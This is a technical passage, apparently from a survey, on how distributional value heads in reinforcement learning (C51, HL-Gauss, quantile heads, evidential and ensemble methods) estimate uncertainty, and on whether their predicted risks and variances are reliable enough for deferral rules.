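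Many critics fall between these extremes. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual way to compute training signals for a language model's critic, mixes observed outcomes with bootstrapped estimates in proportions set by a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the coin toss is $k$ steps away and the critic's means have settled at 0.5, the target is $0.5 + \lambda^k(G - 0.5)$, so its standard deviation is $0.5\,\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, that is 0.475 one step before the toss, 0.30 ten steps before and 0.003 a hundred steps before. A step for a language model is a token, roughly a short word, so a hundred steps is only a few sentences. With $\lambda = 1$, the standard deviation is 0.5 at every step before the toss.

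*Start Classifying* used $\lambda$ = 1, and its critic's predictions have the shape expected when the training targets are final outcomes. On one competition problem, the critic spread probability around both 0 and 1 early in the solution. Later, the probability concentrated near 1 for a correct attempt and near 0 for an incorrect one. Retraining the same critic with $\lambda$ = 0.95 should remove the early double peak, even though the outcome would be no more certain.

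The spread also depends on what the agent will do next. Suppose the agent at B can choose between the coin and a sure 0.5. The two choices have equal means, so an agent that maximises the mean has no reason to prefer either. But C51's prediction at A has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the agent will toss the coin and 0 if it won't. Bellemare and colleagues constructed an example with such a tie in which the predicted distribution alternates forever while its mean stays the same. Rowland and colleagues studied a simplified version of C51 that keeps a separate table entry for each state and action, and proved that its predictions converge if there is a single best policy.

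### The width that training adds

So far, every value has landed exactly on a bin. In general, the encoding itself adds some spread that has nothing to do with the task.

HL-Gauss adds about $\sigma^2$ to the variance, plus $\Delta^2/12$ from rounding to bin centres. With bins 0.1 apart and $\sigma$ = 0.075, the added variance is 0.0065, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.08, or 0.8 bin widths. An HL-Gauss head has this much spread even when it has perfectly learned an outcome that is certain. The bootstrapped head at A would therefore have a spread of 0.08 instead of 0, and the head trained on final outcomes would have a spread of 0.506 instead of 0.5.

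This floor barely affects the ranking of cases by variance, because it is almost the same for every input. A developer who wants the true variance can subtract it. The exception is near the ends of the range, where part of the bell curve falls outside the bins. If the last bin is at 1, HL-Gauss encodes a sure win as a distribution with mean 0.96 rather than 1. Imani and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving ten spare bins at each end.

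The floor also does not build up, because only the mean goes into the next bootstrapped target. In C51 it does build up, because the whole distribution is passed back. Splitting a value $y$ between neighbouring bins $z_i$ and $z_{i+1}$ adds a variance of $(y - z_i)(z_{i+1} - y)$, which is zero when $y$ falls on a bin and peaks at $\Delta^2/4$ halfway between two. The algorithm then uses the widened distribution to build the target for the preceding state, and splits it again. Kaya, Pourghani and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient-Categorical Representations for Bellman-Compatible Average-Reward Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe the projection as a fresh random rounding at each backup, so a prediction made many steps before the reward accumulates the noise of many roundings.

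The projection can add substantial spread on C51's own grid. Its 51 bins from −10 to 10 are 0.4 apart, so one backup can add a variance of up to 0.04. In a game with no randomness, suppose the agent is certain to earn a single reward of 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. One step before the reward, the return is 9.9, which the projection represents as 25% on 9.6 and 75% on 10. Fifty steps before the reward, the return is always 6.05. The ideal C51 head gets that mean right but has a standard deviation of 0.88. Doubling the resolution to 101 bins lowers the standard deviation only to 0.54.

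Unlike the HL-Gauss floor, this extra width varies from state to state, so it can rank states incorrectly by uncertainty. If a fair coin flip is about to give a reward of either 5.6 or 6.4, the head's standard deviation is 0.4, all of it due to the coin flip. A rule based on variance would flag the certain reward fifty steps away before it flagged the coin flip.

Bellemare and colleagues were surprised to see something like this in practice. Atari games are deterministic, yet C51's predictions were often close to bell curves instead of concentrating on one or two values. They attributed this to discretisation, but also listed other sources of apparent randomness, such as a policy that changes during training. In the lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) uses "diffusion error" for the gap between the algorithm's solution and the best approximation on the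 same bins.

One remedy is to bootstrap less often. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) applies C51's projection to targets that sum several observed rewards before adding the model's prediction. With ten-step targets, the certain reward fifty steps away would go through five projections instead of fifty, so the added standard deviation would be at most 0.45.

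Finer bins also help. Rowland and colleagues proved that the learned distribution approaches the true one as the bin spacing $\Delta$ shrinks, but their guarantee is weak at practical bin counts. It bounds the squared Cramér distance (the squared gap between two cumulative distributions, integrated over the range) by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. C51's grid covers a range of length 20, so the squared distance can never exceed 20, yet the bound is 40 when $\gamma = 0.99$. At this range and discount factor, the bound is informative only with more than 101 bins.

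The projection preserves the mean as long as no value falls outside the range, as *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. A range that is too narrow makes the spread too small and also distorts the mean. With bins from 0 to 1, an even chance of 0 or 3 becomes an even chance of 0 or 1, so the mean and standard deviation both fall from 1.5 to 0.5.

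### Binary outcomes

Many language-model critics predict a return that can only be 0 or 1, so a single number $p$, the chance of a 1, describes its distribution completely. The mean is $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the entropy is $-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. However many bins it has, an ideal categorical head trained on final outcomes gives the same information as a scalar head that outputs $p$. *Start Classifying* accepts this for its own critic and presents the bins as a better way to train the scalar, not as a richer prediction.

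Deferring when the variance of such a head is high means deferring on values near 0.5. A partial solution with a 2% chance of success and one with a 98% chance both have a variance of 0.02. Variance is a sensible signal for whether the critic's best guess about the answer will be wrong, since the chance of that is 2% in both cases. An overseer who wants to find solutions that are likely to fail can use the mean, which is low for a nearly hopeless attempt, whereas ranking by variance would place that attempt among the safest.

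A real head can depart from the ideal by leaving probability on the middle bins, which lowers its variance below $\mu(1-\mu)$, the maximum for a distribution between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$. For example, a critic with a mean of 0.5 might have a standard deviation of 0.3, when the maximum is 0.5. Final outcomes never put a target at 0.4 or 0.6, so any probability there beyond what HL-Gauss blurring explains indicates imperfect fit. That misplaced probability could conceivably mark unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the loss makes it do so. Whether a single distribution can reveal what a model has not learned is a separate question.

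The extra bins still help training. *Start Classifying* also tested a critic with only two bins, one for success and one for failure, which are enough to represent any distribution over a binary return. The resulting model averaged 15.50 on the competition benchmarks, slightly less than with a scalar critic, and showed none of the gain from HL-Gauss. That gain must therefore have come from something other than extra information about the outcome. Imani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for ordinary regression. When they predicted the position of CT scan images, the average test error was 0.098 with HL-Gauss, 0.176 with squared error, and 0.153 with a network that learned a full distribution as a mixture of bell curves. They attribute the benefit of HL-Gauss to easier optimisation.

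The binary argument requires the return to take exactly two values, but discounting gives it more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 0.90 for a success after 10 steps and 0.37 for a success after 100, so the distribution also describes how long success will take. Partial credit, length penalties and game scores also produce more than two values.

### When the shape matters

With graded returns, the mean no longer determines the rest of the distribution. Kaya and colleagues compare a process that gives a reward of ½ at every step with one that gives 0 or 1 at random. Both have the same average reward, so a scalar value function is the same for both. But if each process stops at a random time, after ten steps on average, and ½ is subtracted from every reward, the total is always 0 for the first process and has a variance of 2.5 for the second.

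Even a correct distribution has to be reduced to a single score before a deferral rule can use it, and the choice of score matters. Tail measures use only the bad end of the distribution. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The three predictions below all have a mean of 10.

| Prediction | Variance | Entropy | Mean of worst 10% |
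|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster: 10% at 1, 90% at 11 | 9 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Rare jackpot: 90% at 9, 10% at 19 | 9 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Even: 20% each at 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 2 | 1.61 | 8 |

Ranking by entropy would send the even case to a reviewer first, although little can go wrong there. Variance is the same for the disaster and the jackpot. Only the tail measure singles out the disaster, which is the case most overseers would want to see. An even simpler score is the probability of falling below some acceptable limit, which is the sum of the probabilities in the bins under it. With a limit of 5, this is 10% for the disaster and 0 for the others. It is also the only one of these scores that is a probability, so the cost-based deferral rule can use it directly, provided that an error is defined as falling below the limit.

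Another weakness of entropy is that it depends on the encoding as much as on the task. With two-hot targets and bins 0.1 apart, a head represents a certain return of 0.55 by putting half its probability on 0.5 and half on 0.6. The entropy is 0.69, the same as for a fair coin flip between returns of 0 and 1. Variance separates the two cases, at 0.0025 against 0.25. With HL-Gauss and $\sigma$ at 0.75 bin widths, a certain return has an entropy of about 1.2 and the coin flip about 1.9, so the certain return looks almost two-thirds as uncertain as the coin flip. Their variances differ by a factor of 40. Variance is a better default than entropy for value heads.

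Tail measures suit many oversight problems better than either, but they depend on the bins with the least probability, which diffusion distorts most. For the certain return of 6.05 on C51's grid, the predicted worst 10% would average about 4.5. Tail predictions can still be accurate in a small problem with a wide, fine grid. Kaya and colleagues computed predictions for a process with five states, and the averages of the worst 10% tracked those from 100,000 simulated returns per state. That calculation used a fixed policy and no neural network, which made it much easier than predicting returns in a game with C51.

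## Can a single predicted distribution show what a model has not learned?

A single predicted distribution generally can't show what a model has not learned if the model trains on one outcome per case. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has an unknown bias, and the forecast for the next toss is 50% for both. A head that predicts one toss gives the same output for both coins, with a variance of 0.25.

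The forecasts differ only for two tosses or more. The fair coin lands heads twice in a row with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For the unknown coin, suppose a forecaster treats every chance of heads $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability of two heads is then the average of $p^2$:

$$\int_0^1 p^2\,dp = \frac{1}{3}$$

The probability is higher because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, which raises the chance of a second from 1/2 to 2/3.

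The difference doesn't matter for a bet on a single toss, because the best guess is wrong half the time with either coin. A deferral rule based on the chance of error would be right to treat them alike. The difference does matter to an overseer who wants to know whether more data would improve the forecast.

### A return distribution is not a belief

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin to distinguish two meanings of "distribution". One is a belief about the probability of heads, which narrows as tosses accumulate. The other is the distribution of outcomes, which C51 and related methods learn. With a uniform prior and equal numbers of heads and tails, the predicted outcome distribution stays equally wide however many tosses have been observed.

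| Tosses seen | Standard deviation of the belief | Standard deviation of the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Their Lemma 5 shows how confusing the two can lead an agent to choose worse actions. In Thompson sampling, a method of exploration, an agent draws one plausible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. The agent tries actions it is unsure about and stops once it knows they are worse. In the lemma, action 1 gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, action 2 always gives $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ below 1/2, and the agent already knows all this. If it samples from its beliefs about the average rewards, it always picks action 2.

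If it samples from the return distributions instead, the draw for action 1 is 1 half the time, which beats $1-\epsilon$. The agent then takes the worse action on half of all steps and loses $\tfrac12-\epsilon$ each time, so over $T$ steps it loses at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\epsilon\right)T$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 200 points in 1,000 steps, and the rate never falls because there is nothing left to learn. A rule that triggers a help request when the return distribution is wide has the same flaw, because it would trigger requests about action 1 forever.

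It can also be a mistake to treat epistemic uncertainty as a measure of risk. Osband and colleagues point out that a belief about the average outcome can be a poor guide for an agent that cares about risk. An agent that knows the exact odds and payoffs of a gamble has no epistemic uncertainty about it, but may still be right to refuse it.

### Can a head learn to report its own ignorance?

Evidential heads output a belief about the probabilities as well as the probabilities themselves. For a coin flip, the model outputs two positive numbers that work like counts of heads and tails. Counts of 1 and 1 represent the uniform prior, while 500 and 500 represent near-certainty that the coin is fair. With more than two classes or bins, the model outputs one count for each, and the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities.

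The difficulty is in the training. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examined losses that take an ordinary loss and average it over the head's belief. Let $\theta$ be the unknown chance of heads, $\bar\theta$ its mean under the belief, and $y$ the outcome, 1 or 0. With squared error, the averaged loss splits into two terms:

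$$E\left[(\theta - y)^2\right] = (\bar\theta - y)^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

Any spread in the predicted distribution over the coin's chance of heads adds to the loss, so the loss is lowest when there is no spread. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the model would minimize its loss by putting all its probability on a 0.75 chance of heads, and the same is true after 3,000 heads in 4,000 tosses. Bengs and colleagues proved that this also happens with cross-entropy.

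Developers of evidential heads knew that beliefs could become too narrow, so they add a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, for moving away from the uniform distribution. Because these methods apply the penalty to every training example, it sets the belief's width. The best belief under squared error is roughly a bell curve with variance $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.02$, its standard deviation is 0.1 whether the model has seen ten tosses or a million.

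Bengs and colleagues also simulated the best beliefs for a fair coin. The widths they report match a penalty applied once to the whole data set, which favors the method because more data can then outweigh the penalty. Even so, a belief based on 1,000 tosses with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one based on 100,000 tosses with $\lambda = 10$ both had an entropy of 4.87 bits, out of a possible 9.97, so the width did not show which belief was based on a hundred times more data.

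A cleverer loss would not solve the problem. Suppose a learner's honest belief about the coin has mean $\bar p$, and it considers submitting some report $R$. Its expected loss is

$$\bar p\,L(R, \text{heads}) + (1-\bar p)\,L(R, \text{tails})$$

This expression depends on the mean of the belief but not on its width. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it both have $\bar p = 0.5$, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. No loss can therefore give them different single best reports, such as "I know it is fair" for one and "I have no idea" for the other.

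Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, went further and proved that under fairly broad conditions on the loss, some learners do strictly better by misreporting their belief. The result covers real-valued targets as well as classes, and it applies to deep evidential regression, a well-known method for predicting numbers. Their conditions do not cover every loss, so they conclude only that "there seems to be no" loss that rewards honest reporting of beliefs. In their view, a learner needs a prior to estimate its own ignorance, and the prior will influence the estimate.

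An evidential value head would therefore learn the ratios between its bin counts from data. The total count is meant to represent knowledge, but it would depend on the penalty and on how the network happens to generalise. The total can't be treated as a direct measure of knowledge, though it might still rank cases usefully.

### What a second outcome adds

The argument above assumes one outcome per case. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, trained models on two independent outcomes for each input instead. The model predicts one outcome, then sees it and predicts the other. A model that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from the peek, just as an expert gains nothing from copying a classmate's answer. If $p(y)$ is the predicted probability of outcome $y$, and $p(y \mid y)$ is its probability once the model has seen $y$ come up, then the epistemic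 variance is

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\bigr]$$

$V$ is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.5) = 0.083 for the unknown coin, which is the variance of the uniform prior. Johnson and colleagues proved that if the model's predictions about pairs are calibrated, $V$ equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, over inputs the model treats alike. This does not contradict the results of Bengs and colleagues, because the chance of two heads depends on the width of the belief, which is why it was 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the unknown coin.

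Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the true share of people choosing each label is known quite precisely. They also built a harder version with more random labels and scrambled pixels in the middle of each picture. For each method, the table compares the method's estimate of the average squared error in its probabilities with the actual value.

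| Source of the estimate | Original: estimated | Original: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of a single head, $p(1-p)$ | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Evidential head | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

The variance of a single head overestimated the model's error by a factor of two on the original pictures and by more than four on the harder ones, because it includes disagreement among the labellers. The evidential head underestimated its error by a factor of about eight on the original pictures. Only pair prediction gave estimates close to the actual error on both sets.

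Another experiment by Johnson and colleagues is closer to deferral. A model learned to cross a frozen lake by imitating experts who could always see which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model could see the patch only half the time. When it could not, plain imitation sometimes produced a shortcut over the unsafe ice. One expert's route reveals where the ice is safe, so seeing that route changes the model's prediction of another expert's route, and $V$ is high. Filtering out routes with high $V$ led the model to take the safe way round. They present this as a proof of concept.

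Returns are usually numbers, not classes, and *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to numbers. It also works out what the variance of an ordinary calibrated head contains. Suppose a critic cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of position, one worth 2 on average and the other worth 6, and the return in each has a variance of 1. The head's best prediction is the mixture of the two, whose variance is 1 + 4 = 5. The 1 is real randomness, and the 4 comes from the critic's failure to distinguish the two kinds of position. A single head gives only the sum, while a model of pairs gives the 4 separately, as the covariance between its two predicted returns.

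The two outcomes must be independent. Foglia and colleagues showed that entering the same outcome twice gives the total variance of 5. For a critic, getting a second outcome means continuing again from the same state. This is easy in a simulator, and a language model can continue the same partial solution twice, but a robot that has dropped a cup can't return to the state before the drop.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, generalised from two labels per case to any number $k$. Their example is a model that gives every X-ray in a set a 50% chance of needing a cast. One label per scan can't show whether the scans are ambiguous or the model can't tell them apart, but two independent labels can. If the scans are all ambiguous, two doctors who judge each one independently will disagree half the time. If half the scans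 clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, the doctors will always agree.

Their method can also work on an already trained model. Developers group cases with similar predictions, collect several labels for each case in a calibration set, and record how the labels cluster. Two labels per case are enough to split the variance. Recovering the whole distribution of true probabilities takes many more, because the error bound for yes-or-no outcomes shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{k}$ with $k$ labels per case, so 100 labels still allow an error of 0.1.

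These guarantees hold on average over cases like those in the training or calibration data. They can show that a model fails to distinguish between familiar cases, but they don't cover inputs unlike any in those data.

### Comparing several models

The more common way to add epistemic uncertainty is to train several models and see where they disagree. If each member of such an ensemble predicts a distribution, the variance of the pooled prediction splits into two parts:

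$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of the members' variances} + \text{variance of the members' means}$$

By convention, the average of the ensemble members' variances is the aleatoric part of the total variance, and the variance of their means is the epistemic part. Suppose two members predict a 0.1 and a 0.9 chance of success. Each has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the aleatoric part is 0.09. Each mean is 0.4 away from the pooled mean of 0.5, so the epistemic part is 0.4² = 0.16.

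| Members' predictions | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A single head that predicts 0.5 has a variance of 0.25 and cannot distinguish the two rows.

With more than two bins, the variance of the members' means can be zero even when their distributions differ. If one member predicts the single central peak from the start of this report and another predicts the win-or-lose case, both means are 2 and the epistemic part is 0, although the two predictions describe very different kinds of position. An entropy-based version, which Ahdritz and colleagues use, subtracts the members' average entropy (1.29) from the entropy of the pooled distribution (1.55) and gives 0.26.

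Disagreement within an ensemble is informative only if its members disagree where they lack data. In one of Osband and colleagues' examples, eleven training points lie on a line, with a target of 5 for the rightmost point and 0 for the rest. Networks that started from different random weights fitted the points and agreed almost everywhere, including far from any data. Training each network on a different random resample of the points produced disagreement to the right, since some resamples leave out the 5. To the left, every resample contains only zeros, so every network confidently predicted 0. Similarly, if an agent has never seen a reward, its whole ensemble may predict that there is none.

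Their remedy is to give each member a second network with fixed random weights. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts only the ordinary network so that the sum fits the data. The members therefore agree where there are data but tend to differ elsewhere, because nothing there cancels the random networks' outputs. For linear models with normally distributed noise, this procedure (with random noise added to the targets) gives exactly the Bayesian answer. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. In a task where only one of $2^N$ action sequences gave a positive total reward, all the ensembles beat random exploration, but only the one with these "randomized priors" kept learning as $N$ grew towards 60. This experiment tested exploration, and the agent had no option to ask for help.

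Bootstrapped targets can erase disagreement between ensemble members, just as they erased the coin toss at state A in the previous section. Suppose two members value the next state at 0.1 and 0.9. If both train on the shared average of 0.5, they will agree at the current state, and the epistemic variance there falls from 0.16 to 0. Osband and colleagues avoid this by training each member on its own estimate of the next state's value.

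Ensembles have a more basic weakness, because members that share an architecture and training data can share their mistakes. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.1 for half the cases and 0.9 for the other half, and no member can tell them apart. Every member will predict 0.5, and the formula will give 0.25 aleatoric and 0 epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that such methods have this fault in general, because bias that the members share inflates the aleatoric estimate and shrinks the epistemic one. The CIFAR-10H results fit that account, since the ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder pictures while its estimate stayed at 0.014.

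### Bayesian output layers

Ensembles multiply the cost of training. A cheaper option is to keep one network and treat only the weights of its last layer as uncertain. The rest of the network turns each input into a list of features, $\phi$, and the output is a weighted sum of them. With normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and a prior variance of $\lambda$ on each weight, the formula for Bayesian linear regression gives the epistemic variance of a prediction:

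$$\phi^\top \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1} \phi$$

Here each row of $X$ holds the features of one training example, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose there are two features, both variances are 1, and all 100 training examples have features (1, 0). A new input with features (1, 0) gets an epistemic variance of 1/101, or about 0.01. An input with features (0, 1) gets a variance of 1, the full prior variance, because the training data contain no information about the second feature's weight.

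The result depends on the features, so if the network maps a strange input to (1, 0), the variance is 0.01 however strange the input is. A categorical head also needs an approximation, because its softmax rules out an exact formula of this kind. SNGP, one such method in the CIFAR-10H test, estimated an error of 0.005 on the original pictures, where the actual error was 0.052. Using SNGP as a base for pair prediction brought the estimate to 0.054.

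Dropout takes even less compute. It switches off random parts of a network, so repeated predictions vary. Osband and colleagues proved that with a fixed dropout rate, this variation is exactly the same whether the network trains on each example once or a thousand times. The variation therefore need not shrink as evidence accumulates, as epistemic uncertainty should.

### Separating the two kinds with quantile heads

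*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) combines a distributional head with an ensemble of just two extra networks. Each network predicts the quantiles of the return, and the training approximates drawing two samples from a Bayesian posterior over the weights. Half the average squared difference between matching quantiles estimates the epistemic variance. The covariance between the two lists of quantiles estimates the aleatoric variance, because spread that both networks predict probably reflects real randomness in the return.

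Clements and colleagues' definitions divide the total uncertainty differently from the usual formula. If a belief puts equal weight on a network that predicts a 0.1 chance of success and one that predicts 0.9, the two networks' quantiles agree only in the bottom and top 10%. Clements and colleagues' definitions then give 0.05 aleatoric and 0.20 epistemic uncertainty, while the usual formula gives 0.09 and 0.16. Both pairs sum to 0.25. A developer who has tuned a threshold on one set of definitions will need to retune it for the other.

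They also proved that the variance of one network's quantiles overestimates the aleatoric variance, on average, whenever the networks' predicted distributions could still differ in shape. In this example, each network's variance is 0.09, while the aleatoric variance is 0.05.

In a small experiment, an agent could walk along a cliff edge, where wind might knock it off, for an average return of 4.8, or take a longer, safe path for a certain return of 4. Two versions of the agent subtracted a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty, and both learned to take the safe path. The version that used the raw spread of its quantiles as the penalty took longer to learn this and fell more often, because early in training the spread also reflected what the agent had not yet learned, which made the safe path look risky too.

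Like the spread of the bootstrapped scalar head in the previous section, the epistemic estimate covers only uncertainty about the next step's target, not about the whole return. Clements and colleagues still consider it useful for exploration because it identifies rarely visited situations.

### Spread on unfamiliar inputs

A single head may still sometimes give wider predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and Foglia and colleagues' result is one reason to expect this. If a critic was trained on a few strange positions and does not distinguish between them, its best prediction is a mixture of their outcomes, which is wide. A new position that resembles them will tend to get the same wide prediction.

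The softmax can have a similar effect. Suppose a head has two bins, win and lose, and the logits differ by 4 on a familiar winning position. The predicted chance of winning is 0.98 and the variance is 0.018. If an unfamiliar position activates the same features half as strongly, the difference falls to 2, the predicted chance falls to 0.88, and the variance rises to 0.105. A rule that defers when the variance exceeds 0.05 would then defer on the unfamiliar position.

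But an unfamiliar position might equally activate those features twice as strongly. The logits would then differ by 8, the predicted chance of winning would be 0.9997, and the variance would drop to 0.0003. The training loss does not prevent this, because it is computed only on the training data. The same deferral rule would not defer on this position, and would rank it as safer than familiar winning positions.

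## How accurate are learned value distributions in practice?

Researchers need the true return distribution to check a predicted one, and it is rarely available outside a simulator. There, they can save the state of a game, restart from it thousands of times and record the returns. Similarly, they can have a language model finish the same partial solution many times. Studies that did this found that predictions of risk in games were poor, while predictions of success in mathematics were better but still flawed.

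*Value Flows* (2025) compared learned value distributions with a reference built from 5,000 trajectories of a trained agent on one simulated robotics task. C51 produced a noisy distribution with several peaks, while CODAC, another distributional method, collapsed to a single peak. The better of the two was three times as far from the reference as the paper's new model.

A learned distribution can be wrong even when its mean is accurate. In *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026), agents learned the distribution of returns on a chain of states where only the last state gives a reward. With one training objective, the predicted distribution could collapse while its mean stayed close to the means from objectives that fitted the distribution well.

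### Are the predicted risks real?

In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) ran a much larger test on game-playing agents to see whether actions that a head predicts to be riskier than others really are.

Suppose action A always returns 5, while action B returns 3 or 8 with equal probability. The lower halves of the two distributions differ by 2 and the upper halves by 3, so the 1-Wasserstein distance between them is the average, 2.5. The means, 5 and 5.5, differ by 0.5. Prasad's *excess Wasserstein gap* is the distance minus the difference in means, which is 2 here. The gap is positive because B is better on average but worse in its lower half, so a cautious agent might choose A while an agent that maximises the mean would choose B. If B returned 6 or 8 instead, the distance and the difference in means would both be 2, and the gap would be 0. Even a cautious agent would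 then choose B, because it would always return more than A.

Prasad trained agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The agents had three kinds of distributional head: C51 with its fixed bins, QR-DQN with 51 quantiles, and IQN, which can predict the value at any probability level. From each of the 33 training runs, Prasad collected 2,000 game states and ranked them by the gap in predicted mean between the top two actions. Prasad audited 49 states per run, including 14 from the top 2% of the ranking, and simulated 2,000 games for each action from each audited state, with the agent following its usual policy after that action.

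Prasad called a predicted trade-off refuted if the predicted gap was larger than the simulated returns could support at 95% confidence, and confirmed if the simulated gap exceeded the gap between two random halves of the returns from a single action, which is pure sampling noise. Small predicted gaps can meet neither criterion. The table gives the share of predicted trade-offs in the top 2% of each ranking that Prasad refuted.

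| Head | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

Prasad could not confirm a trade-off at any of the 1,617 states after correcting for the number of tests. In a fifth of QR-DQN's top-ranked Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 simulated futures gave the same return, yet the head predicted gaps as large as 0.44. Hidden information does not explain the errors, because Prasad still refuted 80% of QR-DQN's top predictions in Breakout and 91% in Asterix where the observation hid little about the game.

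Lower-ranked predictions were refuted only 5% to 20% of the time, but they may be no more accurate, because a small gap is hard to disprove. To account for this, Prasad shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among the audited states of each run and repeated the test. The refutation rate for the top-ranked predictions was 81% with shuffled predictions and 79% with the real ones, so the head did no better than chance at matching its largest predicted trade-offs to states.

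The correlation between predicted and simulated gaps was also about zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because these games had hardly any trade-offs large enough to detect. The simulated gaps therefore barely varied, and even accurate predictions would have correlated poorly with them. The MinAtar results show that the heads produce many false alarms, but not whether they would miss real risks.

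### A game with known risks

To check that the audit could find real trade-offs, Prasad built RiskyGrid, a corridor of ten steps. At each step the agent takes either a certain 0.5 points or a gamble that gives $0.5 + g$ or $0.5 - g$ points with equal probability. The agent observes $g$, which ranges from 0 to 2. Both choices have the same mean, so they differ only in risk when $g$ is above 0.

Prasad confirmed a trade-off in 143 of 147 states (97%), and the other four had none to find because $g = 0$. Confirmation depends only on the simulated returns, so this figure is evidence about the audit rather than the head, a QR-DQN. The head's predicted gaps had a correlation of 0.92 with the simulated ones, and it identified the safer action 99% to 100% of the time. In a version with gambles as small as 0.05, the correlation was still 0.89.

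A distributional head can therefore learn real risks, at least in an easy case like RiskyGrid, where episodes are short and the screen shows the size of each gamble.

### Do the predictions lead to safer choices?

Even an inaccurate distribution could lead to good choices. Prasad tried two ways of choosing the safer action in top-ranked states where the simulations showed a clear difference between the two actions' worst 10% of returns. One used the head's prediction for the worst 10%, and the other used only its predicted mean. In the table, the loss is how much lower the average of the worst 10% of returns was for the chosen action than for the safer one.

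| Head and game | Safer choice, by tail | Safer choice, by mean | Loss, by tail | Loss, by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C51, Breakout | 65% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C51, Seaquest | 28% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C51, Asterix | 36% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.24 |

QR-DQN's tail predictions helped a great deal in Breakout but hurt in Seaquest. IQN's also helped in Breakout (79% against 42%) but hurt in Asterix (47% against 73%). For C51, the only categorical head in the audit, the mean was the better guide in all three games. The exact percentages are uncertain because each result comes from only 14 to 35 states. Prasad found no rule for telling without simulations whether the tail predictions would help or hurt.

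The Breakout gain may have little to do with risk. Prasad detected no real trade-offs there, and without a trade-off the action with the better tail also has the better mean. QR-DQN's predicted means therefore probably ranked the actions wrongly, and its predicted tails happened to rank them more accurately. Prasad does not draw this inference, but it would explain why the benefit did not carry over to other games.

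### Attempted repairs

In Breakout, more training raised QR-DQN's score but did not make its top predictions more reliable. Prasad refuted 81% of them after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The false trade-offs also differed between runs. When QR-DQN agents trained on the same game from different random seeds, a large gap predicted in one run was typically reproduced at only 3.8% of its size in the others.

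Averaging several networks, which should cancel errors of that kind, only partly did so. With an ensemble of five, the refutation rate fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix. Prasad audited the ensemble's average distribution and did not test whether disagreement among the members could flag false trade-offs, though the large differences between runs suggest that it might.

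Training agents to maximise the average of their worst returns did not help either, with refutation rates of 88% to 98%.

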